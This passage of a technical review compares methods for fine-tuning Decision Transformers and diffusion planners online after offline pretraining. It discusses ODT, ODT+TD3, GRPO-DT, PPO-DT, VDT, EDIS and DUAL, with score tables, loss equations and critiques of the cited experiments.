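
### Results after 200,000 online steps

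Zheng and colleagues tested the method on eight locomotion datasets and two AntMaze datasets, with ten training runs each. They compared it with Implicit Q-Learning, which they also fine-tuned online, and with Soft Actor-Critic trained from scratch on the same number of online steps. These are the average D4RL scores:

| Dataset | Online Decision Transformer: offline | After 200,000 steps | Implicit Q-Learning: offline | After 200,000 steps | Soft Actor-Critic from scratch |
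|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.0 | 97.5 | 63.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 86.6 | 88.9 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 66.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 72.2 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 34.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 68.9 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 70.6 | 34.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.7 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 55.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 40.0 | 40.4 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 55.7 |
| Ant, medium | 91.3 | 90.8 | 99.9 | 100.9 | 30.0 |
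| Ant, medium-replay | 86.6 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 30.0 |
| AntMaze, umaze | 53.1 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 89.5 | learned nothing useful |
| AntMaze, umaze-diverse | 50.2 | 58.2 | 64.4 | 56.8 | learned nothing useful |

The Online Decision Transformer gained a total of 49.72 points across the eight locomotion datasets, while Implicit Q-Learning gained 5.56. Zheng and colleagues emphasise this ninefold difference, but 30.59 of the 49.72 points came from Hopper's medium dataset alone. On the other seven datasets, the Online Decision Transformer gained an average of 2.7 points, and Implicit Q-Learning finished higher on five of them. Implicit Q-Learning also started 37 points higher in total across all eight datasets. The final averages were almost equal, at 75.6 for the Online Decision Transformer and 74.7 for Implicit Q-Learning.

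HalfCheetah is the clearest failure. On the medium dataset, the score went from 42.72 to 42.16, while Soft Actor-Critic reached 55.73 in 200,000 steps with no offline data. This may be because the 200 new episodes, at 1,000 steps each, replaced only a fifth of the 1,000 trajectories in the buffer. But more experience did not help. In *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) ran the method for up to 500,000 steps, and the score ended at 42.27, close to the dataset's own average of 40.68.

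The gains in the table also come from comparing separately trained models. The offline scores are from models trained for 100,000 updates, while fine-tuning started from models pretrained for at most 10,000. Zheng and colleagues kept pretraining short because they found that training a model until it converged could hurt its exploration.

Yan and colleagues report the change within each run, and some of the gains look much larger. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, the score rose from 20.1 to 83.3. But the fully trained offline model of Zheng and colleagues had already scored 86.6 on that dataset, so most of this rise probably reflects training that the model could have completed offline rather than anything it discovered online.

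The Online Decision Transformer gained 35.4 points on the simpler AntMaze dataset, where it nearly matched Implicit Q-Learning, and 7.99 on the more diverse one. (The main results table in *Online Decision Transformer* lists a final score of 56.00 on the diverse dataset, but the stated gain matches the 58.19 in its appendix.) These results are sensitive to the set-up. Yan and colleagues subtracted 1 from every reward to provide a denser signal and used different training settings. In their runs, the score fell from 54.0 to 15.9 on the simpler dataset and from 52.0 to 0 on the diverse one.

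### Which parts of the method matter

Relabelling appears to be essential. Without it, the model quickly stopped improving on Hopper's medium dataset and settled at a lower return. The choice of initial trajectories mattered less. Filling the buffer with the best ones worked only slightly better than choosing them at random.

Zheng and colleagues compared the method with a deterministic variant on Hopper to test how much randomness matters. The variant's performance began to decline after 600,000 online steps with a small network. It improved at first with a larger network, then fluctuated and got worse. The stochastic version remained stable at both sizes.

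That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. The deterministic variant has no entropy floor, but it also predicts a single action and minimises squared error. None of the ablations removes the entropy term while keeping the normal distribution and the likelihood loss. Hopper's medium dataset produced most of the locomotion gain, yet the entropy term's weight fell to zero in the example run on it. This suggests that the term may have contributed little there, and the sampled actions may have provided enough variety without it.

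The nearest experiment to the missing ablation is in *Maximum-Entropy Regularized Decision Transformer with Reward Relabelling for Dynamic Recommendation* (Chen, Wang and Yao, 2024), which added the same entropy floor to a Decision Transformer and tested it on recommending products in a simulated online shop. Without its exploration component, the system did better at first but later declined, which Chen, Wang and Yao attribute to unfamiliar situations. One would expect this if exploration hurts performance at first and helps later. However, the system also used a learned value function to relabel returns, and the paper describes the ablation only as removing the "online exploration goal", which may not mean the entropy floor alone.

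### Why the method stalls on poor data

Yan and colleagues explain the weak results by comparing two derivatives. A Decision Transformer learns how the action changes with the requested return, ∂a/∂R, but improving a policy requires how the return changes with the action, ∂R/∂a. Inverting the first does not generally give the second, because different actions may lead to the same return.

They illustrate this with a task that has one state and one step. The action a lies between −1 and 1, and the reward is

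r(a) = (a + 1)² if a ≤ 0, and r(a) = 1 − 2a if a > 0.

The best action is 0, which gives a reward of 1, but the dataset contains no actions near it. The dataset has 100 actions close to −1, with rewards just above 0, and 28 actions between 0.5 and 1, with rewards between 0 and −1.

A learner can still find the peak by comparing the rewards of nearby actions. At a = −0.95 the reward is 0.0025, and at a = −0.94 it is 0.0036, so a slightly larger action is better. On the other side of the peak, the reward is −0.2 at a = 0.6 and 0 at a = 0.5, so a smaller action is better. DDPG, a standard method that learns a Q-function and moves the action toward higher value, found the peak quickly.

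The Online Decision Transformer receives a target return of 1 and has to predict the matching action. Near a = −0.95, the action increases by about 0.01 for each increase of 0.001 in the return, so extending that trend in a straight line to a return of 1 would give an action of about 9. Clipped to the limit of 1, this action earns −1, the worst possible reward. A neural network need not extrapolate in a straight line, but no example in the data favours the correct action over this one. In the experiment, the model never found the peak. Relabelling could only add more examples of low returns and the actions that produced them.

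Both methods explored with very little noise in this test, at most 0.01 in either direction. More noise might have helped the Online Decision Transformer, because an occasional action nearer the peak would have given it a better example to imitate. But the same small amount of noise was enough for DDPG.

Yan and colleagues also make a more general argument from Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee for return-conditioned models. Under that guarantee, the possible gap between the target and the actual return grows as runs that earn the target become rarer in the data. Returns far above the average must be rare, because doubling the distance from the average cuts the largest possible share of such runs to about a quarter. As the target rises, the possible gap therefore grows faster than the target, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the actual return must fall.

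That conclusion is too strong. The guarantee bounds how badly the model can do, and some environments reach that bound. When the bound grows, the guarantee becomes useless, but a particular model may still perform well. For example, doubling the target did no harm in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Still, the argument is a good reason not to rely on a high target to produce a high return when the data contain nothing similar.

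### Results on weaker data and in later tests

Experiments by Yan and colleagues support their explanation. They pretrained the method on data from random policies for four walking robots and fine-tuned it for up to 500,000 steps. The average final score was 17.6. Hopper's score rose by 27 points, but HalfCheetah's stayed near 2 and Ant's fell by 6.

Data quality made a similar difference on the four Adroit tasks. The average final score was 99.1 with expert data, 9.8 with human demonstrations and 7.3 with cloned data. On the pen task with cloned data, fine-tuning lowered the score from 46.9 to 22.9.

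The Online Decision Transformer is now mainly a baseline that newer methods surpass. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) compares it with four other fine-tuned methods. It came last on Adroit and on both random and medium-quality locomotion data, and third on AntMaze, although some of its competitors used many more online steps.

Researchers still build on it and encounter the same limits. In *OnDeFog*, Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues (2026) adapted it for robots that sometimes lose sensor readings, and compared the result with an offline method designed for the same problem. On the medium datasets other than Hopper's, the fine-tuned model generally did slightly worse. Yotsufuji and colleagues suggest that the model's own episodes were no better than the recorded ones, so adding them to the buffer lowered the quality of the training data.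 They also attribute its poor result on HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset to insufficient exploration.

Yan and colleagues tried to improve exploration on the Adroit tasks with cloned data without changing the imitation objective. They first raised the target return gradually from the dataset's average towards the expert's, so that the model would never have to extrapolate far, but this did not work. They then had an expert policy control the start of each episode before the model took over, beginning with 100 steps and using fewer as training went on. This added behaviour to the buffer that the model would not have found by itself, but the model still failed to learn the hammer task. The same transformer solved the task without the expert when they added a gradient from a learned Q-function to the imitation loss.

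## What changes when fine-tuning follows the reward?

Yan and colleagues added the gradient that solved the hammer task but kept the imitation loss. Luo and Zhu dropped that loss from fine-tuning in 2026.

### Adding a critic to the imitation loss

The method from Yan and colleagues is called ODT+TD3, with ODT short for Online Decision Transformer. TD3 is a standard algorithm that trains two Q-functions, or critics, and trusts the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overrate actions. For a transition with reward r and next state s′, both critics move towards

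y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the policy's action in s′ plus a little noise. (Slowly updated copies of the critics supply the estimates on the right.) The transformer then minimises

L = L_imitation − α Q₁(s, π(s, g)),

averaged over the steps of each excerpt. Here π(s, g) is the action that the model outputs in state s for return-to-go g, and α is 0.1 during fine-tuning.

Even such a small weight can have a large effect, because the actions that the model imitates change over time. In the one-step task from the previous section, the reward to the left of the peak is (a + 1)², and most recorded actions are close to −1. Suppose the imitation loss is the squared distance from the recorded action and the critic is accurate. If the recorded action is −0.95, the combined loss is lowest at about −0.944. The model then takes that action, records it and imitates it in the next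 round. Each round increases the action's distance from −1 by 11 per cent, so the action reaches the peak at 0 after about 29 rounds. With imitation alone, the action would stay at −0.95.

The imitation term still matters on difficult tasks. When Yan and colleagues removed it and used TD3 gradients alone, results on the walking robots were nearly as good, but performance on Adroit, the simulated hand, collapsed. A likely reason is that the hand has many more joints, so there are many more unfamiliar actions whose value the critic can overestimate.

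Hindsight return relabelling doesn't interfere with training the critics, because they learn from a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and replacing the target return changes none of these. Yan and colleagues also tried gradients from PPO, another standard algorithm, and got poor results.

### Why relabelling distorts importance ratios

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower that of the others. The difference between an action's result and the expected one is its advantage, Â. Because each batch of data serves several updates, the policy soon differs from the one that collected the data. An importance ratio corrects for this:

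w = π_new(a | s, g) / π_old(a | s, g).

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take an action, each recorded use of that action counts double. This correction divides the new policy's probability of the action by the old policy's, so it works only if the recorded actions were sampled from the old policy.

Luo and Zhu point out that relabelling violates this condition. Suppose Hopper acts with a target return of 7,200 and earns 2,000. After relabelling, the formula treats its actions as samples from the old policy with a target of 2,000, which may behave quite differently. Take a state with two possible actions:

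| Policy | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, target 7,200 (collected the data) | 90% | 10% |
| Old policy, target 2,000 | 10% | 90% |
| New policy, target 2,000 | 20% | 80% |

The relabelled ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2 for left and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for right. Left makes up 90 per cent of the data, so its total weight is 1.8, but it should be 0.2, which is how often the new policy goes left. Right makes up the other 10 per cent, so its total weight is 0.09 when it should be 0.8.

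With continuous actions, a small update can also greatly change the probability density of a recorded action that lies far from the policy's mean. The entropy floor for Hopper guarantees a standard deviation of about 0.09. If an update moves the mean of a normal distribution of that width by 0.01 towards an action one standard deviation away, the ratio of new to old density is 1.11. If the action was 0.5 away, because the robot chose it under another target, the ratio is 1.84. These ratios multiply across joints and time steps.

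In Luo and Zhu's experiments, relabelling made the ratios highly unstable. On Hopper, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed, and on the Adroit door task it never learned. Training was much more stable on both tasks without relabelling. The instability probably explains why PPO failed for Yan and colleagues, who had kept relabelling.

Relabelling works with importance sampling if the ratio's denominator keeps the original target, as in π_new(a | s, 2,000) / π_old(a | s, 7,200). Luo and Zhu's claim that the two are fundamentally incompatible is therefore too strong. In the example, the ratio is then 0.22 for left and 8 for right, which gives the correct total weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The variance is higher, however, because the few samples of right each count eight times.

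In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a correction of this kind for robots that follow written instructions. If a robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead, a vision-language model relabels the attempt as "put the tape in the bowl". An exact correction multiplies the ratios for the current step and all earlier ones, because a different instruction would also have led the robot through different states. In their data the median product was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and 16.6 per cent of the products were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the current step's ratio, whose median was 0.94, and accept some bias.

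On simulated manipulation tasks, Xu and colleagues' method matched the final performance of plain GRPO with about a fifth of the attempts. On a physical robot arm, it raised the success rate from 0 to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22 per cent. The method relabels instructions rather than returns, so it might not carry over to a Decision Transformer.

### GRPO-DT: comparing short pieces of behaviour

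GRPO comes from the training of language models. It scores several answers to the same question and uses their average as the baseline, so it needs no learned value function. Luo and Zhu adapt it to Decision Transformers by comparing several short continuations from the same state. On Hopper, one iteration of their method, GRPO-DT, works like this:

1. The model acts for a full episode with a target of 7,200. The episode goes into a buffer that holds up to 32, with its original targets.
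2. The program samples 16 episodes from the buffer and picks four restart points in each.
3. It resets the simulator to each restart point and runs eight sub-trajectories from there. In each one, the model samples its actions for 15 steps and then takes its mean action for another 400.
4. It adds up the discounted rewards over all 415 steps to get a score r for each sub-trajectory, and computes the advantage Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
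5. The model trains on the 15 sampled steps. The other 400 only serve to measure their consequences.

If two of the eight sub-trajectories score 110 and six score 100, the better two have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes the 15 actions in the better two more likely.

Short sub-trajectories help identify which actions caused a good result. When Luo and Zhu compared whole episodes on Ant's medium dataset, every action in an episode received the same credit, and the model failed to learn. Sub-trajectories that were too long also made training unstable, while very short ones were too similar to give a useful comparison. With too few evaluation steps, training became unstable or collapsed. An action that makes the robot fall two seconds later can look good for the first second. Starting each group of sub-trajectories from the same state also helped, because otherwise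 one can score well just by starting from a better position.

The ratio covers the whole sub-trajectory as well:

w = ∏ π_new(aₕ | sₕ, gₕ) / π_old(aₕ | sₕ, gₕ),

where the product runs over its sampled steps. The model maximises the average of

min(w Â, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â) − β KL(π_new ‖ π_ref).

The clip function limits the ratio w to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once w exceeds 1 + ε for a good sub-trajectory, making that sub-trajectory more likely brings no further benefit. The KL term, with a weight β of 0.001, discourages large departures from a recent copy of the policy.

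On Hopper, ε is 0.2, so the upper clipping limit is 1.2. If an update makes each of the 15 actions 2 per cent more likely, w is 1.02¹⁵ ≈ 1.35, and the model stops learning from that sub-trajectory. With a separate ratio for each action, each ratio would be only 1.02, and learning would continue. Luo and Zhu found the product more reliable than separate ratios. It also did better than the geometric mean, which would be 1.02 here. They suggest the product works well because clipping quickly removes outdated sub-trajectories.

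GRPO-DT keeps the Online Decision Transformer's entropy floor but averages entropy over the sub-trajectory. Entropy now trades off against reward instead of imitation accuracy, which encourages the policy to act less randomly where random actions would lower the reward and keep its variety where they are harmless.

### Restarting where the action varies

To choose restart points, the program computes σₕ², the variance of the policy's action at step h, averaged over the action dimensions. It then picks step h with probability

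pₕ = exp(σₕ²) / Σ exp(σₖ²),

where the sum runs over all steps k of the episode.

Luo and Zhu describe this variance as predictive uncertainty, but like policy entropy, it does not measure a lack of data. It is still suitable for choosing where to restart, because if the policy nearly always takes the same action in a state, the eight sub-trajectories will be almost identical and the model will learn little from comparing them. Restarting where actions vary helps the model choose among actions it already takes, but does not direct it towards new ones.

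In the ablation, choosing restart points by variance led to faster learning than choosing them at random. This is some evidence that a signal close to policy entropy can guide online fine-tuning, but the formula only mildly favours high-variance states. A state with a standard deviation of 0.18 is only 2.5 per cent more likely to be picked than one with 0.09. Even a state with a standard deviation of 1 would be only 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the one with 0.09. Unless the variances in the experiment were large, the rule was close to random choice, and the difference between the learning curves could be partly due to chance.

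### PPO-DT: predicting the baseline

PPO-DT, also from Luo and Zhu, uses neither groups nor restarts. It collects eight full episodes per iteration (16 on the door and hammer tasks) and trains a separate network V to predict the return from each state. The advantage of an action is

Âₕ = Σ (γλ)ˡ [rₕ₊ₗ + γV(sₕ₊ₗ₊₁) − V(sₕ₊ₗ)],

summed over l = 0, 1, 2 and so on to the end of the episode. The bracket is positive when a step turned out better than V predicted. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a surprise ten steps later counts for 54 per cent of an immediate one.

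PPO-DT then maximises the same clipped objective, with a separate ratio for each action because each action has its own advantage. It keeps the KL term and the entropy constraint. The value network minimises its squared error against the target Âₕ + V(sₕ).

Both methods make little use of the transformer's ability to process sequences. For the walking robots, pretraining uses 20-step excerpts, but during fine-tuning the model receives only the current state and return-to-go. The same is true of most of the other tasks. With such limited input, the Decision Transformer works much like an ordinary policy network, so the results provide evidence mainly about the training objective and little about sequence modelling.

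### Scores by type of data

Luo and Zhu compared the methods on 17 datasets, with three training runs each. These are the average D4RL scores, where IQL is Implicit Q-Learning and "offline" is the pretrained Decision Transformer:

| Data | Offline | IQL | ODT | ODT+TD3 | PPO-DT | GRPO-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, random | 12.69 | 40.82 | 20.13 | 82.28 | 107.70 | 106.71 |
| Walking robots, medium and medium-replay | 59.88 | 102.21 | 85.13 | 111.18 | 116.66 | 129.61 |
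| Adroit, human and cloned | 13.59 | 25.15 | 8.06 | 97.93 | 65.20 | 109.18 |
| AntMaze, two simple mazes | 57.50 | 45.61 | 76.54 | 99.53 | 23.50 | 96.89 |

The walking robots are Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. HalfCheetah, on which the Online Decision Transformer had made no progress, is missing.

PPO-DT is unreliable outside the walking tasks. It scored about 130 on both hammer datasets and 94 on the door task with human data, but only 0.19 on the door task with cloned data. On the pen task, fine-tuning lowered the score from 43.3 to 27.1 with cloned data and from 33.1 to 9.9 with human data. It also lowered the score from 50 to 0 on the simpler AntMaze dataset and from 65 to 47 on the more diverse one.

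GRPO-DT was more consistent, with the highest score on five of the six Adroit datasets. Its one weak result was on Hopper's medium-replay data, where it averaged 83.6, below even the Online Decision Transformer's 87.7.

Luo and Zhu write that only GRPO-DT and ODT+TD3 made meaningful progress on AntMaze. But in their own table, two older methods also scored well. The Online Decision Transformer rose from 50 to 89.3 on the simpler dataset, and Implicit Q-Learning reached 91.2.

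### How much of the gain comes from the objective?

Comparing the Online Decision Transformer with ODT+TD3 gives the best answer. Both collect whole episodes, relabel them and train on them many times. The main difference is that ODT+TD3 adds a critic, which raised the average from 20 to 82 on random data and from 8 to 98 on Adroit. With differences this large, the reward gradient almost certainly matters.

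How a method uses its value function also matters. Implicit Q-Learning learns a Q-function, as ODT+TD3 does, but uses it to decide which recorded actions to imitate most strongly. ODT+TD3 can move an action beyond the recorded ones, in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. This difference may explain why Implicit Q-Learning reached only 41 on random data, though Luo and Zhu attribute that score to inaccurate value estimates.

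The further improvement from ODT+TD3 to the policy-gradient methods is harder to interpret, because those methods used more data. According to Luo and Zhu, they required several to tens of times as much interaction with the environment. Luo and Zhu's settings suggest the difference can be even larger. On Hopper, one iteration of GRPO-DT runs 512 sub-trajectories of up to 415 steps, or about 212,000 steps if the robot never falls. The Online Decision Transformer collects at most 1,000 steps per iteration, and its entire fine-tuning run in the original tests used 200,000 steps.

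PPO-DT needs at most 8,000 steps per iteration on Hopper, yet it did as well as GRPO-DT on random data. GRPO-DT uses more simulation, which seems to matter more on the harder tasks.

The policy-gradient methods need less computation to train. Luo and Zhu count 8 × 256 gradient updates per iteration for these methods, compared with roughly 300 × 256 for the Online Decision Transformer and ODT+TD3. Using more environment steps to save computation makes sense in a fast simulator, but not on a physical robot, where each step takes time and may break something.

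Three runs per dataset also leave considerable uncertainty. On Walker2d's random data, GRPO-DT averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 33, so its ranking against PPO-DT is unreliable. But the gaps between either method and pure imitation on random data are far too large to be noise.

GRPO-DT's restarts are a separate advantage. A simulator can return a robot to the exact position and speed it had in mid-stride, which is generally impossible in the real world. For settings without such restarts, Luo and Zhu offer a variant that samples a group of actions in one state and scores them with a TD3 critic. This variant needs less interaction and performed well on Ant's medium-replay dataset, the only one they tested it on, but it loses the benefit of training without a critic.

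*GR2PO* (2026) uses neither restarts nor critics. It runs robots in parallel environments and compares the returns they earn from the same time step onwards. But two robots at step 300 may be in very different situations, and Luo and Zhu found that mixing states within a group made GRPO-DT less stable.

Neither Luo and Zhu nor Yan and colleagues trained the same models from scratch as a control. After pretraining on random data, the Decision Transformer scored only 2 on Hopper and 5 on Walker2d, and PPO-DT then raised those scores to 107 and 109. Nearly all of the final skill must have come from online learning, and the same algorithm might have done equally well from random weights. But pretraining could still have made the transformer easier to train. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) describes fully online training as harder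 for transformers than training that includes offline data.

### Using values before fine-tuning as well

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Decision Transformer*, bring value functions into the offline stage too. Their model, VDT, learns a Q-function and a state value V. To train V, it minimises

|τ − 1(Q < V)| · (Q − V)²,

where 1(Q < V) is 1 if the recorded action is worth less than V and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.7, good actions pull V up with a weight of 0.7 and bad ones pull it down with a weight of 0.3. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 1, V settles at 0.7 instead of the average, 0.5. The Q-function learns from the rewards of the next few steps plus the value of the state they lead to.

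The transformer then minimises

exp(3[Q(s, a) − V(s)]) · ‖π(s, g) − a‖² − 0.5 Q(s, π(s, g)).

The exponential makes the model imitate good actions more closely. In the example, the action worth 1 gets a weight of 2.5 and the action worth 0 gets 0.12. The last term pushes the model's own action towards higher value, as in ODT+TD3. When VDT acts, it proposes one action for each of several target returns, predicts five steps ahead and uses the Q-function to choose one.

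During online fine-tuning, VDT follows the same routine as the Online Decision Transformer, including relabelling. Relabelling causes no conflict here because VDT's loss contains no importance ratio. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the balance between relabelled imitation and reward gradients as an open problem.

On the six medium and medium-replay datasets that Zheng, Shen and colleagues tested, VDT's average rose from 73.6 to 85.9 during fine-tuning, and the Online Decision Transformer's rose from 62.9 to 70.5. VDT gained more online, but about 70 per cent of its final lead already existed after offline training.

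The AntMaze results need more caution. VDT's score rises from 100 to 110 on one maze, although 100 should be about the highest possible score. Its offline score on another maze is 30 in one table and 20 in the next. The online comparison also leaves out random datasets and ODT+TD3.

VDT's offline scores help to show where online data were needed. Luo and Zhu report the average score of the recorded trajectories, which makes a rough comparison possible on the three cloned Adroit datasets:

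| Task | Recorded trajectories | Decision Transformer, offline | VDT, offline | GRPO-DT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 108.6 | 43.3 | 145.6 | 111.2 |
| Hammer | 8.1 | 0.7 | 19.6 | 140.5 |
| Door | 12.3 | 0.1 | 30.6 | 96.4 |

On the pen task, the data already contained good behaviour that the Decision Transformer failed to learn. GRPO-DT more than doubled the Decision Transformer's score by fine-tuning, but VDT scored even higher with no new data. On the hammer and door tasks, the recorded trajectories were mostly poor, and VDT improved on them only modestly. GRPO-DT's much higher scores there probably depended on online experience, although a better offline method might still learn more from the same data.

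## What happens when planners that generate whole trajectories learn online?

In 2022, Ajay and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a Decision Diffuser online and using the entropy of its state sequences to guide exploration, but no published experiment appears to have done this. Some researchers have fine-tuned a diffusion planner online without an entropy signal, and others have used entropy with diffusion models that output one action at a time. De Santi and colleagues maximised the entropy of a whole pretrained diffusion model, but tested this on images.

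The proposal also doesn't specify how to use entropy. Ajay and colleagues took the idea from the Online Decision Transformer, in which Zheng and colleagues use a minimum entropy to keep actions varied on average. An agent could instead explore most where its generated futures differ most. A 2026 experiment tried something close to this second approach, with a negative result.

### Generating training data for another learner

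A diffusion model can help with online learning without choosing any actions. *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces EDIS, which uses one to produce extra training data for an ordinary actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a Q-function. EDIS generates single transitions (a state, an action and the next state) rather than plans.

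Many methods reuse the offline data during fine-tuning, but those data come from states that the improving policy no longer visits and actions it would no longer take. A diffusion model trained on the same data, p, has the same fault. EDIS therefore samples from

q(s, a, s′) ∝ p(s, a, s′) · exp(−E₁(s) − E₂(a | s) − E₃(s′ | s, a)).

Each term E, called an energy, corrects one mismatch. E₁ compares how often the model generates a state with how often the current policy visits it. If the policy visits a state four times as often as the model generates it, exp(−E₁) is 4, and EDIS generates that state four times as often as before. E₂ does the same for the policy's actions, and E₃ for the results of actions in the real environment.

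These ratios are unknown, so three networks estimate them from examples. The network for E₁, for instance, learns to distinguish states in the agent's latest episodes from states the diffusion model generates. At each denoising step, the program uses the gradient of the energies to push the sample towards the current policy's experience. Diffuser guides its samples in the same way, but with the gradient of a predicted return.

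Liu and colleagues added EDIS to two existing methods and fine-tuned them for 200,000 online steps on 21 D4RL datasets. Adding EDIS raised Cal-QL's average score from 69.0 to 87.1 and Implicit Q-Learning's from 59.2 to 66.4. About half of Cal-QL's gain came from three datasets on which it had done badly without EDIS. On Hopper's random data, for example, its score rose from 17.6 to 98.1. Implicit Q-Learning, which imitates actions already in its data, improved only from 10.0 to 12.1 on the same data.

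A generated transition can't show what an untried action would do. EDIS makes better use of the experience the agent already has, and the resulting policy may collect better data. The guidance is also far from perfect. On one AntMaze dataset, it reduced the divergence between generated and visited states only from 0.98 to 0.91, where 1 means no overlap.

### Estimating uncertainty in a distilled planner

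Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the diffusion model act and estimate how much it has yet to learn. Their method, DUAL, works as follows:

1. A diffusion planner learns from the offline data to generate short trajectories of states and actions in 32 denoising steps.
2. A copy learns to do in one step what the original does in two. Repeating this reduces the 32 steps to one.
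3. The first action of the generated trajectory becomes the mean of a policy, which trains further with a critic.
4. The program estimates the uncertainty in the policy's weights.
5. Online, the agent varies its actions more where this uncertainty is high, and trains on the old and new data together.

Step 4 uses a Laplace approximation. At the end of training, the loss L is near a minimum. If it rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well. If it hardly rises, other values would have fitted almost as well. The approximation treats the weights as normally distributed around their trained values θ̂, with covariance

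Σ = (∇²L(θ̂))⁻¹.

For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. Bui and colleagues apply this only to the network's last layer, which takes about five minutes of a four-hour training run.

DUAL then draws five sets of weights, which give five policies with mean actions μₘ and variances σₘ². The agent samples its action from a normal distribution with the average mean, μ̄, and the variance

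(1/5) Σ [(μₘ − μ̄)² + σₘ²].

Suppose each policy has a standard deviation of 0.1. If all five propose a torque of 0, the agent's action also has a standard deviation of 0.1. If they propose −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the action's standard deviation rises to 0.3. DUAL thus gets some of the benefit of an ensemble from one trained network.

The estimated spread measures uncertainty about which action to prefer, not about where an action leads. The loss weights each recorded action by its estimated value, −Σ Q(s, a) log π(a | s), and treats those estimates as correct. Multiplying all rewards by ten would therefore cut the estimated spread to about a third, although the agent would have learned nothing new.

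DUAL also adds variance in proportion to the gap between the state the planner predicted and the state that followed. This helps the agent detect when the environment has changed since the offline data were recorded. But like any signal based on prediction error, the added variance never fades in a random environment.

Bui and colleagues compared six methods over a million online steps, with five training runs each. These are the average D4RL scores:

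| Method | What chooses the action | Exploration signal | Walking robots (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-Learning | ordinary policy | none added | 82.8 | 66.6 |
| EDIS with Implicit Q-Learning | ordinary policy | none added | 84.8 | 67.3 |
| Diffuser | diffusion planner | none added | 82.8 | 68.9 |
| Diff-QL | diffusion policy | none added | 86.8 | 70.7 |
| DACER | diffusion policy | entropy of its actions | 89.0 | 71.7 |
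| DUAL | policy distilled from a planner | uncertainty in the weights | 89.9 | 81.9 |

Bui and colleagues came closest to directly testing the fine-tuning half of the proposal. They trained Diffuser offline, then continued training it on a mixture of old and new data, and it did about as well as Implicit Q-Learning. The two methods were also close in an offline comparison by Ajay and colleagues on the same nine walking datasets, where Diffuser averaged 75.3 and Implicit Q-Learning 77.0. The settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but a diffusion planner does not seem to gain much more from online data than a standard method.

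DACER is relevant to the entropy half because it adds an entropy estimate to Diff-QL, made by sampling 200 actions and fitting a mixture of normal distributions to them. The estimate raised scores by 2.1 points on the walking robots and 1.0 on AntMaze. DUAL's lead over DACER on AntMaze is much larger than that gain, but 43 per cent of the lead comes from a single dataset, and the two methods differ in more than their exploration signals.

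The experiment closest to the full proposal used Frozen Lake, a small grid world in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. Bui and colleagues made slips more frequent online than in the offline data. They replaced DUAL's five sets of weights with five samples from a single set, each starting from different noise, so that the spread of the model's own plans determined how much the agent explored. This version did about as well as one with no uncertainty estimate, while the Laplace version did better. One would expect this, since samples from a single model cannot show where it lacks data. However, the test covered only one simple task and measured the spread of first actions, not of whole state sequences.

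The ablations moderately support DUAL's uncertainty estimate. On Hopper's medium dataset, removing it lowered the score from 88.2 to 83.4, and removing the planner lowered it to 82.1. Neither drop is large given standard deviations between 3 and 4. In a version of Hopper where the friction changed between the offline and online phases, removing the uncertainty estimate lowered the score much more, from 48.0 to 30.8. Reducing the 32 denoising steps to one lowered the score on the medium dataset by about four points but made the agent 31 times faster.

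### Policy gradients through the denoising steps

Another option is to make the outputs that earned more reward more likely. PPO needs the probability of each action under the old and new policies, but this probability is intractable to compute for a diffusion model. Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization (DPPO), which *REFINE-DP* (2026) applies to a humanoid robot, avoids computing that probability directly by treating every denoising step as a decision. Each step samples from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. With ten denoising steps per action, an episode of 100 actions becomes 1,000 decisions, and the environment responds after every tenth.

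GRPO works the same way. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses it for robot navigation, and *FeaXDrive* (2026) uses it for a driving planner, with a reward that also depends on whether a vehicle could follow the trajectory. These methods train the model as a policy even when it outputs a trajectory, because they treat the trajectory as one large action and do not search among alternatives.

Online fine-tuning can still bring large gains. In *DiPLO* (2026), a diffusion model generates motions for a robot that must move around and handle objects, and a separate controller carries them out. Fine-tuning the diffusion model with a variant of PPO raised task success from 51 to 96 per cent without changing the controller. This is good evidence that rewards can improve a pretrained trajectory generator, but not that entropy or any other uncertainty signal is needed.

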